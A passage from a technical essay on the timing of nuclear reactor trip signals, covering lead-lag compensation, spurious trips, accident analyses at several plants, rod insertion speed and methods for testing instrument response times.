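| Extra filter on either signal | 0 or 2 s | at most 2 s | removes noise from fast thermometers |

At McGuire, the thermometers sit in thermowells, metal pockets that project into the pipe, and the license gives the resulting thermal delay as about 5 seconds. With the lead on ΔT at its limit of 8 seconds and the two lags at their limits of 3 and 2 seconds, the net advance is 3 seconds, so on a long ramp the signal still trails by about 2 seconds. The license therefore credits the overtemperature trip with protecting the core only if the transient is "slow with respect to thermal delays". Faster events require neutron detectors,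 whose signals are not delayed by the time water takes to travel or metal takes to warm.

### The same trips in digital form

The original design used the average temperature and ΔT because Westinghouse planned, in the 1960s, to wire four thermometers into one electrical bridge that would give both quantities directly, with less error than subtracting two absolute readings. Better electronics soon made the bridge unnecessary, but by then the two quantities were already built into the protection system.

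For the AP1000, a newer reactor design, Westinghouse's *Bases of Digital Overpower and Overtemperature Delta-T (OPΔT/OTΔT) Reactor Trips* (2009) describes separate delay compensation for the hot-leg and cold-leg temperatures. Water passes the hot-leg thermometer after leaving the core, so the hot-leg circuit must offset the water's travel time as well as the delay in the thermometer and filter. Water passes the cold-leg thermometer before entering the core, so the designers subtract its travel time from the delay that the cold-leg circuit must offset.

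The AP1000 also compensates for all the delays after the measurement. The computer calculates the margin to trip, which is the setpoint minus the measured power, and applies a lead-lag function to it. The reactor trips when the result falls below zero. If the margin is shrinking by 2 points per second and the net lead is 3 seconds, the trip comes when 6 points remain, which covers the time the breakers take to open and the rods take to fall. This is the forecast trip described above, with a lag added to limit noise, and it sets aside margin in proportion to the actual rate.

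Too much lead can be as harmful as too little. A longer lead on the cold-leg temperature signal makes power read higher when the cold leg cools, which brings the trip sooner, but makes power read lower when the cold leg warms, which delays the trip. Westinghouse states that the temperature time constants have no "conservative" direction and that plants must set them equal to the values in the safety analysis. A longer lead on the margin is always safer, so the analysis value is a minimum. For pressure, the computer uses the lower of the raw and compensated values, so the compensation can bring the trip forward when pressure is falling but can't delay it when pressure is rising.

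### Falling steam pressure

When a pipe carrying steam to the turbine breaks, the steam generators lose heat quickly and the reactor coolant cools, which in most conditions raises the core's power. Many plants start their emergency cooling, and with it a reactor trip, when steam line pressure is low. *Optimization of OPDT Protection for Overcooling Accidents* (Benčik, Grgić and colleagues, 2015) reports that this signal has a lead of 48 seconds and a lag of 8 seconds at Krško in Slovenia. During a long, steady fall in pressure, the signal therefore runs 40 seconds ahead of the true pressure. If pressure falls by 1 psi per second, after eight seconds the compensated signal is 33 psi below its starting point, while the true pressure has dropped by only 8 psi.

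The advance fades once pressure stops falling, so a small break that lowers the pressure slowly, or only for a while, may never bring it to the setpoint. The overpower delta-T trip must cover such breaks. Benčik and colleagues simulated breaks from full power and found that the protective response changed between 0.0221 and 0.0222 square meters. The larger break set off the emergency cooling signal, and the smaller one led to an overpower delta-T trip.

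### Trips on neutron flux

Neutron detectors respond almost instantly, so a rate trip on their signal can respond to events too fast for thermometers. A high positive flux rate trip applies a rate-lag unit to the power signal and shuts down the reactor when the output passes a threshold. The table uses a hypothetical unit with a time constant of 2 seconds and a threshold of 5% of rated power.

| Steady rise in power, points per second | Time until the trip signal | Rise in power by then |
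|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | no limit |
| 3 | 3.6 s | 10.8 points |
| 5 | 1.4 s | 6.9 points |
| 20 | 0.27 s | 5.3 points |

If power rises more slowly than 2.5 points per second, the unit's output levels off below the threshold and the trip never acts, however high the power climbs. The unit responds to sudden events, such as reactor pressure ejecting a control rod, and has to work alongside an ordinary high-power trip.

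Combustion Engineering combined the two functions in one trip, the variable overpower trip. Its setpoint rises with the measured power, staying a fixed step above it, but only at a limited rate and only up to a ceiling. The company's *Calculation of Trip Setpoint Values, Plant Protection System* (1984), written for Unit 1 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, gives a step of 9.8% of rated power, a maximum rate of 10.6% per minute and a ceiling of 110.0%.

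At a steady 60% power, the setpoint is therefore 69.8%. If power starts to rise by 5 points per second, the setpoint barely moves and the reactor trips two seconds later at 70.2%. If power rises by 20 points per minute, the setpoint follows at about half that speed, and the reactor trips after 63 seconds at 80.9%. If power rises more slowly than about 13 points per minute, it can reach the 110% ceiling before the reactor trips. Operators can so raise power at a normal pace without resetting anything, while a fast rise from part power trips the reactor far below the level that a fixed trip would allow. Near full power, the rate limit makes almost no difference because the step already takes the setpoint nearly to the ceiling.

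The calculation behind these values also shows an advantage of comparing a signal with its own recent past. The engineers subtracted 5.2 points for channel error to get from the accident analysis to the ceiling, mostly because of uncertainty in calibrating the power signal, but they subtracted only 0.2 points from the step. If the channel reads 4 points high, the setpoint that follows it is also 4 points too high, so the difference between them is still correct.

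Some trips use a logarithmic signal but respond to the level of power rather than its rate of change. Palo Verde's high logarithmic power trip, for use at very low power, acts at about 0.8% of rated power. On a logarithmic scale, instrument error multiplies the reading by a factor rather than adding a number of percentage points. The allowance for this error is a factor of about 2.3, which together with a small further offset accounts for the gap between the setpoint and the 2% that the accident analysis assumes.

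A log-rate trip responds to how fast the logarithm of power rises, so it is the same as the short-period trip that many research reactors have. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, for a pressurized water reactor that the French company Areva planned to sell in the United States, lists both a high rate of change of neutron flux and a low doubling time among the reactor's trips. The doubling time is 0.69 times the period.

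*Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error* (Laratta, 2013) gives the log-rate trip setpoint on CANDU reactors as 15% per second, which corresponds to a period of 6.7 seconds. The trip acts at the same period whether power is at a millionth of its rated value or at half of it, so it can stop a fast start-up accident long before any level trip would. A rise with a period of 10 seconds doesn't set it off, even though power would grow from 0.001% to 100% in less than two minutes, so a trip on high power has to stop it.

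### The cost in spurious trips

Noise in the signal limits how much lead a designer can use. When the input makes a sudden small step, the output of a lead-lag unit jumps by τ1/τ2 times the step before it settles. The factor is 2.7 for the typical ΔT circuit, 6 for Krško's steam pressure and 7.5 for the average temperature. Ellenberger and colleagues warned that a longer lead makes a channel faster but adds noise and reduces operating margin, so it should be used with caution. A setting that is too strong can also drive the circuit to the end of its output range, as the NRC (1991) described at McGuire and other plants.

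Much of this noise is real temperature change, because water leaves the core in streams of different temperatures that have not fully mixed when they pass the thermometers. In a Westinghouse patent, *Overtemperature and Overpower Delta Temperature Operating Margin Recovery Method and Reactor System*, Srinivasan (2009) describes plants where the hot-leg temperature jumps by 1 to 3 °F, stays there for several seconds and then returns. In the example from Ellenberger and colleagues, the full-power ΔT is 61.6 °F, so a jump of 1 °F adds 1.6% to ΔT, which the lead-lag unit briefly amplifies to 4.3 points. The same jump raises the average temperature by half a degree, which the other lead-lag unit multiplies by 7.5, lowering the overtemperature setpoint by about 3.6 points. Together these effects would take up almost 8 of the 12 points between normal operation and a trip. In practice the thermometers'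 lag softens the jump, but a swing of 3 °F could still come close to causing a trip.

The usual remedy is a filter, which is another lag. After a sudden step, a 2-second filter cuts the peak output of the 8-and-3-second circuit from 2.7 times the step to 1.5. But it also takes two seconds off the advance that the circuit is meant to provide on a long ramp.

Yun Deok-ju (윤덕주, 2001) examined this trade-off for Korean plants in *Study on the Optimization of Controller Time Constant for OTDT/OPDT Reactor Trip*. Kori Units 3 and 4 automatically reduced turbine load, an action called a runback, if two of three channels showed ΔT above 106%. The overpower trip was set at 109%. While power was being raised, the ΔT signal from one loop swung to 106.65% and set off one of the two signals needed for a runback. Measurements showed larger temperature swings after plants removed the small bypass pipes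 that had carried coolant samples to the thermometers and mounted thermometers directly in the main pipes.

Yun ran data recorded at Yonggwang Unit 1 through mathematical models of the circuits with different time constants, and found the smallest margin left before each runback signal.

| ΔT lead | Filters | Average temperature lead | Smallest overpower margin | Smallest overtemperature margin |
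|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | none | 22 s | 3.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 12 s | 2 s | 22 s | 4.3 points | 8.8 points |
| 8 s | none | 20 s | 2.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 8 s | 2 s | 20 s | 4.8 points | 9.3 points |

These data predate the pipe replacement, which Yun expected to reduce the margin by about 3.5 points. With the old settings, no overpower margin would remain. A filter alone would leave 0.8 points, less than the 1 point Yun wanted, so the study recommended both filters and shorter leads, which would leave 1.3 points. Shortening the leads without a filter reduced the overpower margin, which is odd because a shorter lead should magnify swings less. Yun doesn't explain this result.

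The recommended settings reduce the lead on ΔT by 4 seconds and add 2 seconds of lag, so on a long ramp the signal reaches the trip value up to 6 seconds later than before. Yun judged that the channel would still meet its total limit of 8 seconds, but called for new safety analyses of four events, including a steam line break and a withdrawal of control rods at power, reasoning that changing a lead has the same effect as changing the setpoint.

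Engineers at Krško faced the same choice and rejected the faster circuit. The plant made the same change of thermometers in 2013. Benčik and colleagues then simulated a sudden drop in the temperature of the water fed to the steam generators, which cools the reactor and raises its power. They compared ways of treating the cold-leg temperature in the overpower trip.

| Treatment of the cold-leg signal | Peak heat output of the core |
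|---|---|
| Old thermometers in bypass pipes | 107.7% |
| New thermometers, 2 s lag | 109.5% |
| New thermometers, 7 s lag | 111.9% |
| New thermometers, 30 s lead and 10 s lag | 103.4% |

The lead-lag circuit was clearly best in the simulation, since it tripped the reactor before power had risen much. But it was very sensitive to external electromagnetic interference and caused unnecessary trips in normal operation, so the plant chose the 2-second lag. With the lag, the trip came 4.1 seconds later than with the old thermometers. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, power peaked at 117.8%, close to the 118.6% in a published reference analysis. The plant accepted a peak about six points higher in a rare event to avoid unnecessary trips in normal operation, which have safety risks of their own because every shutdown stresses equipment and requires other safety systems to work.

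Srinivasan's patent proposes avoiding part of the tradeoff by filtering only the hot leg, where the streams cause the swings. Filtering both legs also slows the response to a real change in the cold leg, such as the cooling after a steam line break. With a filter of one to four seconds on the hot leg alone, the cold-leg signal reaches the trip without the filter's delay. This works only for noise from the hot leg, so it wouldn't have helped at Krško, where an electrical disturbance affected the cold-leg circuit.

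Counting noise puts a similar limit on log-rate trips at very low power. If a detector counts about 100 neutrons per second and a circuit compares each second's count with the one before, random scatter alone makes the apparent rate vary by about 14% per second, nearly the CANDU trip value. Comparing five-second counts cuts the scatter to about 1.3% per second, but the circuit then needs ten seconds of data for a full reading. That delay may do little harm at such low power, since power can multiply several times and still be far below a dangerous level.

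### A Canadian proposal for moving setpoints

Laratta, an engineer in Ontario, argues that fixed setpoints are the wrong design for CANDU reactors altogether. These reactors have overpower trips with many flux detectors spread through the core, and engineers calculate the setpoints in advance from simulated detector readings. The difference between simulated and real readings then becomes an error that they must allow for. Laratta would let the real readings set the trip value:

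setpoint of a detector = S₀ × (reading − rate of change of reading) / highest reading

Only S₀ still comes from the safety analysis. A detector in a low-flux region gets a proportionally lower setpoint, so it can trip as early as one in a high-flux region. The rate term, which is a lead of one second in the terms used above, lowers every setpoint while power is rising. According to Laratta, this gives the shutdown system about one second to reverse the rise in power without exceeding the limits for a slow rise.

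He would extend the idea to other trips. The high-pressure setpoint would be a fixed level chosen for slow events, minus a rate term for fast ones. He suggests replacing the log-rate trip with a trip on the logarithm of power, with a setpoint that falls as the log rate rises. This would respond to rises slower than 15% per second and avoid the spurious trips that clouds of neutron-absorbing poison now cause at very low power. In a later paper, *Fixed Setpoints Introduce Error in Licensing Probability*, Laratta (2015) maintains that fixed setpoints do not perform well for either safety or avoiding spurious trips.

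Laratta's proposal is one author's argument, and he writes that a full demonstration would need an actual licensing calculation. Westinghouse plants have had setpoints with rate terms for decades, so the general idea isn't radical. The proposal's weak point is noise. Its equation contains a pure rate of change with no lag to smooth it, so a fluctuation of half a percent within a tenth of a second would briefly lower the setpoint by about 5%. A working version would need a filter, and at Krško and Kori, filtering cancelled part of the time gained from the lead.

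## Accident calculations that include the delay

Ordinary trips have already passed the kind of licensing calculation that Laratta's proposal still needs. Analysts simulate an accident until the trip condition occurs, continue the simulation through an assumed delay and a rod drop at an assumed speed, and check how close the core comes to its limits. US plants report the results in chapter 15 of their safety analysis reports. *Accident Analyses* (2018) is that chapter for the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina, a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor that produces 2,900 megawatts of heat.

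### The assumed delays

At Summer, the total delay to trip runs from when the trip condition occurs until the rods begin to fall. It therefore ends slightly later than the response time in the license, which ends when the coils lose voltage. The last column below adds the 2.7 seconds that the analysts allow for the rods to travel about 85% of the way into the core.

| Trip | Value assumed in the analysis | Delay until the rods begin to fall | Time until the rods are about 85% in |
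|---|---|---|---|
| High neutron flux | 118% of rated power | 0.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Low coolant flow | 87% of normal loop flow | 1.0 s | 3.7 s |
| Turbine trip | none | 1.0 s | 3.7 s |
| Low voltage at the coolant pumps | none | 1.5 s | 4.2 s |
| High pressurizer pressure | 2,450 psig | 2.0 s | 4.7 s |
| Overtemperature delta-T | varies | 8.5 s | 11.2 s |

In the neutron flux trip, the fall of the rods takes up most of the time, so faster electronics could save half a second at most. In the overtemperature trip, most of the time passes before the rods move, because the 8.5 seconds include the slow response of the thermometers.

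### Why the rods act late

A rod falling freely would cover 85% of a 12-foot core in about 0.8 seconds. The Summer analysts allow more than three times as long because water in the guide tubes slows the rods and a slow fall is the cautious assumption. They stop counting at 85% because the rods then enter the dashpot, a narrow section of tube where trapped water cushions the end of the fall.

The first part of the fall does little to shut the reactor down. The rods enter from the top, where the neutron flux is low, so they have few neutrons to absorb. The effect of an absorber at any height is roughly proportional to the square of the flux there. If φ is the flux and x the depth as a fraction of the core's height, then

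share of shutdown reactivity at depth x = (sum of φ² from 0 to x) / (sum of φ² from 0 to 1)

The next table applies this formula to two invented flux shapes. One is symmetrical, φ = sin(πx), and the other is skewed toward the bottom of the core, φ = x sin(πx). For simplicity, the rods fall at a constant speed and are 85% inserted after 2.7 seconds.

| Time after release | Depth of the rods | Share of shutdown reactivity, symmetrical flux | Share of shutdown reactivity, flux toward the bottom |
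|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.6 s | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| 2.4 s | 75% | 91% | 79% |
| 2.7 s | 85% | 98% | 94% |

The Summer analysis uses a curve based on a flux skewed toward the bottom of the core, although such a flux is relatively rare. It assumes that the rods eventually remove 4.8% reactivity, which is less than the calculated amount available.

Power starts to fall well before the rods are fully in. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission are delayed neutrons, which emerge seconds after the fission, and a steady chain reaction depends on them. If the rods remove as much reactivity as the delayed neutrons supply, power drops by half almost at once. That takes only about an eighth of the 4.8%, and the rods in the example remove that much after 0.9 seconds with the symmetrical flux and 1.4 seconds with the other. This half-second difference equals the assumed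 delay of the neutron flux trip.

### Rod withdrawal at power

If a fault in the control system pulls a group of control rods out of the core while the plant is running, power rises. The turbine still draws the same amount of steam, so the coolant warms. Both changes lower the DNBR. The Summer analysts simulated this event at 100%, 60% and 10% power, over a range of reactivity insertion rates. They relied on the high neutron flux, overtemperature delta-T and high pressurizer pressure trips.

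The fastest withdrawal need not be the worst, because the fuel gives some protection against it. A fuel rod takes about 5 seconds to pass most of a change in power on to the coolant. In a fast rise, the neutron detectors trip the reactor before much of the extra heat has left the fuel. In a slower rise, the heat leaving the fuel keeps up with the power, and the coolant has time to warm before power reaches 118%. If the rise is slower still, the overtemperature trip acts first, because it responds to the warming.

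A simplified model shows where one trip takes over from the other. Power rises steadily from 100%, and the heat output lags it by 5 seconds. Each extra point of heat output warms the coolant by 0.03 °F per second. At the normal temperature the core can tolerate a heat output of 130%, falling by one point for each degree of warming. The neutron flux trip has Summer's setpoint of 118% and delay of 0.5 seconds. The overtemperature trip acts when heat output reaches 120%, minus one point per degree of warming. Its temperature signal leads the actual temperature by 26 seconds, as in the typical Westinghouse circuit, and its delay is Summer's 8.5 seconds. The rods stop the rise 2 seconds after they begin to fall. Apart from the values taken from Summer and the typical circuit, the numbers are invented.

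| Rise in power, points per second | Trip that releases the rods | Rods begin to fall after | Heat output when the rise stops | Warming of the coolant by then | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | neutron flux | 4.1 s | 112.9% | 0.9 °F | 16.3 points |
| 2 | neutron flux | 9.5 s | 114.0% | 1.9 °F | 14.1 points |
| 1 | neutron flux | 18.5 s | 115.6% | 4.0 °F | 10.5 points |
| 0.63 | both together | 29.0 s | 116.4% | 6.6 °F | 7.0 points |
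| 0.3 | overtemperature | 43.3 s | 112.1% | 7.4 °F | 10.5 points |
| 0.1 | overtemperature | 83.9 s | 108.1% | 9.9 °F | 12.1 points |

The margin is smallest where the two trips release the rods at the same moment. An analysis of only the fastest and slowest withdrawals would miss that case, so analysts calculate the minimum DNBR across the whole range of withdrawal speeds.

The effect of a slow channel also depends on how fast power rises. If the neutron flux trip takes one second longer, the margin shrinks by 4.1 points when power rises at 5 points per second, but by only 1.5 points at 1 point per second. The fast cases lose the most margin, but they also had the most to begin with. An extra second in the overtemperature trip reduces the margin by 0.7 points at 0.3 points per second. The crossover has the least margin but also the best backup, since a one-second delay in either trip alone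 has almost no effect while the other still acts on time. If both are a second late, the margin there falls by 1.1 points.

The real analysis must meet limits on both cooling and fuel temperature. The NRC's evaluation of the report by Ellenberger and colleagues, included in Rahe (1986), gives a minimum DNBR of 1.3 and a maximum temperature of 4,700 °F at the center of the fuel. It also requires the water in the hot leg to stay below its boiling point. Otherwise, extra power would turn water into steam without raising its temperature, and delta-T would no longer track power. The Summer analysis uses higher DNBR limits of 1.43 and 1.42, depending on the position in the fuel assembly, because its limits include uncertainties in the starting conditions.

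### A pressure rise after the turbine stops

When the turbine stops drawing steam, the coolant warms and expands. The NRC's *Westinghouse Four-Loop Design Transients*, a training manual, explains that the extra volume flows into the pressurizer, where the rising water compresses the steam above it and raises the pressure.

Suppose that pressure starts at the normal 2,235 psig and rises by 50 psi per second. It reaches Summer's assumed trip value of 2,450 psig after 4.3 seconds, and the rods begin to fall 2 seconds later, at 6.3 seconds. If they stop the rise after another 2 seconds, pressure peaks at 2,650 psig. The usual limit for such plants is 110% of the design pressure of 2,485 psig, or about 2,735 psig. The remaining 85 psi would allow another 1.7 seconds of delay. A real plant also has safety valves, which would open and slow the rise before pressure reached that peak.

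A trip signal can come much earlier from the turbine, either from position switches on the stop valves that cut off its steam or from a drop in its control oil pressure. Such a signal is an anticipatory trip, because it responds to the cause before the dangerous variable has moved. With Summer's 1-second delay for a turbine trip, the rods in the example would begin to fall at 1.0 seconds and stop the pressure rise at 3.0 seconds. Pressure would peak at 2,385 psig, and the high-pressure trip would never act.

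The Summer analysts nevertheless do not count this trip among the protections for a loss of load or turbine trip. They rely instead on the high pressurizer pressure and overtemperature trips and on safety valves, probably because the turbine's sensors and cables run through a building not designed to the same earthquake standards as the reactor's own protection. The anticipatory trip adds margin in most real events, but the plant has to be safe without it.

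An anticipatory trip can also protect against a loss of coolant flow. Suppose all the coolant pumps lose power and the flow falls as 1/(1 + t/12), where t is in seconds, so that it halves in 12 seconds. The flow reaches the low-flow trip's setpoint of 87% after 1.8 seconds, and with Summer's 1-second delay the rods begin to fall at 2.8 seconds, when flow is down to 81%. The low-voltage trip's 1.5-second delay starts when the pumps lose power, so the rods begin to fall 1.3 seconds sooner, with flow still at 89%. A trip with a longer delay can be faster if its signal appears earlier. The low-voltage trip would not help if a pump stopped for a mechanical reason, because the voltage would still be normal.

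Which assumptions are cautious depends on the limit that the analysts are checking. The Summer chapter presents the loss of load both with and without automatic pressure control, and neither simulation is the worst case for both the pressure boundary and the fuel. The control uses water sprays and relief valves to lower the pressure peak, which helps the pressure boundary but delays the high-pressure trip and leaves the fuel with less margin to boiling.

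### Pressure and scram speed in a boiling water reactor

In a boiling water reactor, water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Steam slows neutrons much less than liquid water does, so a core with fewer bubbles is more reactive. If the turbine valves shut suddenly, the rising pressure collapses some of the bubbles and power jumps, which produces more heat and steam.

*SSES-FSAR*, the safety analysis report for the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, describes a mild event of this type. A pressure regulator fails and the turbine's control valves close sharply. Pressure at the turbine inlet rises within about 2 seconds, until a backup regulator reopens the valves. The analysts expect neither pressure nor neutron flux to reach its trip value. If the valves stayed shut, the reactor would have to trip very quickly.

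The license limits for these trips are much shorter than those at Summer. *System Analyses for Elimination of Selected Response Time Testing Requirements* (Green, Khan and Sullivan, 1994), a General Electric report for the owners of boiling water reactors, reproduces the tables for several plants. One plant allows 0.06 seconds for the trip on closure of the turbine stop valves, 0.09 seconds for high neutron flux and 0.35 seconds for high pressure in the reactor vessel.

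The valve trip also starts sooner. Sound travels through the steam at roughly 500 meters per second, so a pressure wave from a valve 120 meters away takes about a quarter of a second to reach the vessel, and by then the valve trip has already sent its signal. A pressure trip can't begin its 0.35-second response until the wave has raised the pressure to the trip value, so it comes at least half a second later, and power can increase severalfold in that time.

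Control rods in this type of reactor enter from below, and water under pressure drives them in. Their speed affects how much power the plant may produce. Instead of DNBR, engineers use the critical power ratio, which is the power at which cooling of a fuel assembly would fail divided by its actual power. The ratio drops during a sudden pressure rise, and it must not fall below a safety limit. The plant therefore has to operate at or above

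operating limit = safety limit + largest drop in any expected event

Faster rods end the power jump sooner, so the drop is smaller. Many licenses therefore set one operating limit for rods that only just meet the required speed and a lower one for rods that tests have shown to be faster. For rods between these speeds, the limit changes in proportion to the measured time.

In an invented example, the safety limit on the ratio is 1.07. The ratio drops by 0.29 if the rods take 0.90 seconds to reach a certain depth and by 0.23 if they take 0.70 seconds, so the operating limits are 1.36 and 1.30. If tests show an average of 0.75 seconds, the operating limit is 1.315, and the hottest assembly may produce about 3.4% more power than it could under the 1.36 limit. Under the 1.30 limit, it may produce 4.6% more.

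The boiling water rule gives the operator a commercial reason to keep the rods fast, whereas the analysis at Summer treats rods that take 2.0 seconds the same as rods that take 2.7. The rule also makes the plant's permitted power depend on its scram tests, so a test that overstated rod speed would let the plant run with too little margin.

### Rod ejection, where the trip comes too late

A reactor trip is too slow for the first moments of a rod ejection. This accident begins when the housing around a control rod drive breaks and the pressure in the reactor vessel pushes the rod out of the core, typically within about a tenth of a second. If ejecting the rod adds more reactivity than the delayed neutrons supply, power can grow without those neutrons, with a period of hundredths of a second.

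What stops the rise is feedback from the uranium-238, because the burst of power heats the fuel and removes the reactivity that drives it. A standard simplified model, known as the Nordheim-Fuchs model, treats the core as a single lump and ignores any heat that leaves the fuel during the burst. It gives

period = Λ / e

fuel temperature rise by the time of the peak = e / α

peak power = C × e² / (2Λα)

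Here e is the reactivity in excess of the delayed neutron share, Λ is the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next, α is the reactivity lost per degree of fuel heating, and C is the heat needed to warm all the fuel by one degree.

Plausible values for a core of Summer's size are an excess of 0.13%, a generation time of 20 microseconds, a reactivity loss of 0.0025% per °C and a heat capacity of 25 megajoules per °C. The period is then about 0.015 seconds. Power peaks at about 42,000 megawatts, more than 14 times the rated power, when the fuel has warmed by an average of 52 °C. By the end of the burst, it has warmed by 104 °C. The burst lasts about 0.05 seconds, measured at half its height, and releases less heat than the core produces in one second at full power.

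At low power, Summer uses a neutron flux trip with an assumed value of 35%. In the model, power passes that value 0.08 seconds before the peak. With the 0.5-second delay, the rods begin to fall about 0.42 seconds after the peak. Setting the trip a thousand times lower would start the rods only a tenth of a second earlier, which is still after the burst has ended.

The trip is still necessary because feedback reduces power but does not shut the reactor down. Power would continue at a lower level after the burst and keep heating the fuel. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes similar roles for feedback and the safety system in another rapid power rise, where the self-limiting effect matters because it "limits the power during the delay for the safety system to respond".

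Power concentrates around the ejected rod's empty channel, where the fuel may heat many times more than the average, so the average temperature rise in the model does not show that the fuel survives. The Summer analysts therefore use a detailed model of heat flow inside the fuel rod to calculate the fuel and cladding temperatures at the hottest spot. They can use steady-state estimates of fuel temperature for slower events, but a rod ejection is over long before the heat can leave the pellets.

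### How much extra delay a plant can absorb

The owners of boiling water reactors hoped to drop some response time tests, so they wanted to know how much harm a slower channel would do. Green and colleagues asked instrument technicians how long an instrument's delay would have to be for them to notice it during a calibration. Half of the technicians estimated 3 seconds or less, and 85% said 5 seconds or less. Some who estimated more than 10 seconds were thinking of level sensors with long fluid-filled tubes, which the plants did not use where response time mattered.

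The report then considers what would happen if individual trip functions took 5 seconds to respond, about 15 times the limit for the fastest function it covers.

| Function | Allowed response time | Effect of a 5-second response, according to Green and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip on low water level | 1.03 to 1.05 s | Emergency water systems start at a much lower level, so they still work as intended |
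| Reactor trip on high water level | 1.03 to 1.05 s | The level rises by less than 2 inches more |
| Reactor trip on high vessel pressure | 0.33 to 0.55 s | Trips on valve position or neutron flux normally act first |
| Closing the steam line valves on high steam flow | 0.5 to 1.0 s | The radioactive release stays within the limits |
| Isolating small process lines after a break | varies | The valves may have to wait 10 to 13 s for a diesel generator in any case |

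The strongest numerical evidence concerns the emergency cooling systems, which respond in tens of seconds. Green and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of a large pipe break. Delaying the core spray by 11 seconds raised the peak cladding temperature by 84 °F, and delaying the low-pressure injection by 15 seconds raised it by 131 °F. Delaying the spray by 10 seconds and the injection by 9 seconds together raised it by 137 °F. For either system alone, the increase is about 8 or 9 °F per second, so a 5-second delay would add roughly 40 °F. Green and colleagues give a realistic peak of about 1,000 °F, and the limit is 2,200 °F.

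Much of the evidence for the reactor trips is an argument about which trip acts first. The high vessel pressure trip is only a backup when the valve trips are working. But plants switch off the turbine valve trips at low power, where the bypass to the condenser can take most of the steam, and the pressure trip may then be the one that shuts the reactor down. Green and colleagues point out that pressure changes more slowly at low power, but they suggest a separate evaluation for plants that relied on the pressure trip when calculating their low-power fuel limits, typically below 30% to 45% of rated power. They still expect the fuel in these plants to be safe because its margin is large at such power levels.

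The case for the high water level trip is also incomplete. The report's rough calculation of the level rise is reasonable, since a feedwater flow 10% above 40,000 gallons per minute would raise the level only about 1.7 inches in 5 seconds. But the report doesn't show that the fuel limits still hold, saying only that plants can confirm this with their own analyses.

The study does not show that every trip could safely be 5 seconds late. It leaves out extra delays in the neutron flux electronics and the turbine valve switches, which are the fastest protection against a pressure rise. In the rod withdrawal model, a neutron flux trip 5 seconds late would let the core exceed its cooling limit by 7.5 points if power rose at 5 points per second. The study also delays only one trip function at a time and assumes the others work normally. A shared cause, such as the same aging part in several kinds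 of channel, could slow the backup trips too.

NRC staff had already rejected the first version of the owners' report as written. Wermiel (1993), in *Meeting with the Boiling Water Reactor Owners Group Response Time Testing Committee*, an NRC memo about a draft of the new version, records that the owners had analyzed the accidents "on a realistic basis". A realistic analysis uses the likely behavior of the plant, whereas a licensing analysis uses cautious assumptions. Realistic results can show that a delay would probably do little harm, but not that the plant would still meet its licensing limits. The 5 seconds are also a survey estimate of the delay technicians would notice, and the survey did not test whether they noticed it.

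### What the assumptions can and cannot cover

The Summer analysis combines several unfavorable assumptions. The trip acts at the far end of its error allowance, the channel takes its full assumed delay, the rods fall slowly, the neutron flux is skewed toward the bottom of the core, and the rods remove less reactivity than calculated. For accidents that use the older method, the analysts also start from unfavorable conditions, such as power 2% too high and a pressure error of 50 psi. These conditions are unlikely to all occur at once, so a real event should usually end with more margin than calculated.

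This extra margin is hard to measure. In a slow rod withdrawal, a faster rod drop makes little difference, and in a rod ejection it makes almost no difference to the first peak. Some assumptions have no direction that is safe for every event, so the analysts use strong reactivity feedback for some events, weak feedback for others, and both for several. For the rod withdrawal, they also consider a core in which warmer water adds reactivity, which makes the power rise harder to stop. A short delay in one channel can't simply make up for a long delay in another, because the two may protect against different events.

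The results also apply only to the plant the analysts modeled. The NRC manual, whose examples come from a simulator of one Westinghouse plant, warns that even minor changes in setpoints or equipment capacities could significantly change the response. A plant that replaces its thermometers or valves therefore has to check whether the old calculation still represents it.

The models use an assumed delay, so their results are the same whether or not the installed relay meets it. The Summer chapter refers to startup tests that showed actual instrument errors and delays were no greater than assumed, but those tests were done when the plant was new. If a neutron flux relay later became one second slower, the calculated margin would not change, but in the simplified rod withdrawal at 5 points per second the real margin would shrink from 16.3 points to 12.2.

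## Tests of sensor, channel and rod response times

Instruments can slow down over years of service, so plants measure response times again at intervals after startup. In *A Practical Means for Pressure Transducer Response Verification*, Cain and Foster (1977) reported that concern about slowing sensors had led the NRC to require response time checks of the entire protection channel, including the sensor. They developed a unit that could test pressure sensors without removing them from the plant.

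### Pressure sensors

In a hydraulic ramp test, technicians isolate the transmitter from the plant and connect it and a fast reference sensor to a pressure source. The pressure changes at a constant rate, and the measured response time is the delay between the two outputs reaching the same value. The reference sensor has to be much faster than the transmitter because the test measures only the difference between their lags. If the reference lags by 10 milliseconds and the transmitter by 50, a long ramp gives 40 milliseconds.

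The patent *Response time verification of in situ hydraulic pressure sensors in a nuclear reactor* uses both a slow and a fast ramp to find an upper bound on the response time for every pressure transient the sensor must follow. One ramp may not be enough because the delay depends on the signal's shape, as it did in Hinds's bench tests.

Technicians can also apply a sudden step in pressure. According to AMS's *Noise Analysis* (2022), a page by a Tennessee company that tests plant instruments, ramps are more common because most accident analyses assume ramp-like pressure changes.

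The measured response time depends on the test signal. *Response to a Request for Additional Information* (2000), a letter to the NRC from Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, describes the step test used at Unit 3. The plant used a step equal to 10% of the instrument's range, centered on the setpoint, and timed the output to the halfway point. An instrument with a first-order lag covers half a step in 0.693 time constants but trails a long ramp by a full time constant, so the step test gives a time about 31% shorter than the delay on a ramp. To correct for this, the last column below gives the slowest measurement divided by 0.693.

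| Millstone transmitter | Manufacturer's time constant | Slowest step measurement | Delay on a long ramp, if a single lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurizer pressure | 0.2 s | 0.050 s | 0.07 s |
| Containment pressure | under 0.2 s | 0.090 s | 0.13 s |
| Pressurizer level | under 0.2 s | 0.120 s | 0.17 s |
| Coolant flow | under 0.2 s | 0.152 s | 0.22 s |
| Steam generator level | 0.5 s | 0.35 s | 0.50 s |

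The operator noted that the transmitters generally tested faster than the manufacturer's figures, and attributed this to the different test methods. The correction supports that explanation for the steam generator level and coolant flow transmitters, which are no longer faster once it is applied. The pressurizer pressure transmitters are still faster after the correction. An error of a few hundredths of a second matters little in a trip that allows a second or more. The operator also wrote that Westinghouse's safety analyses use the same halfway convention as the tests.

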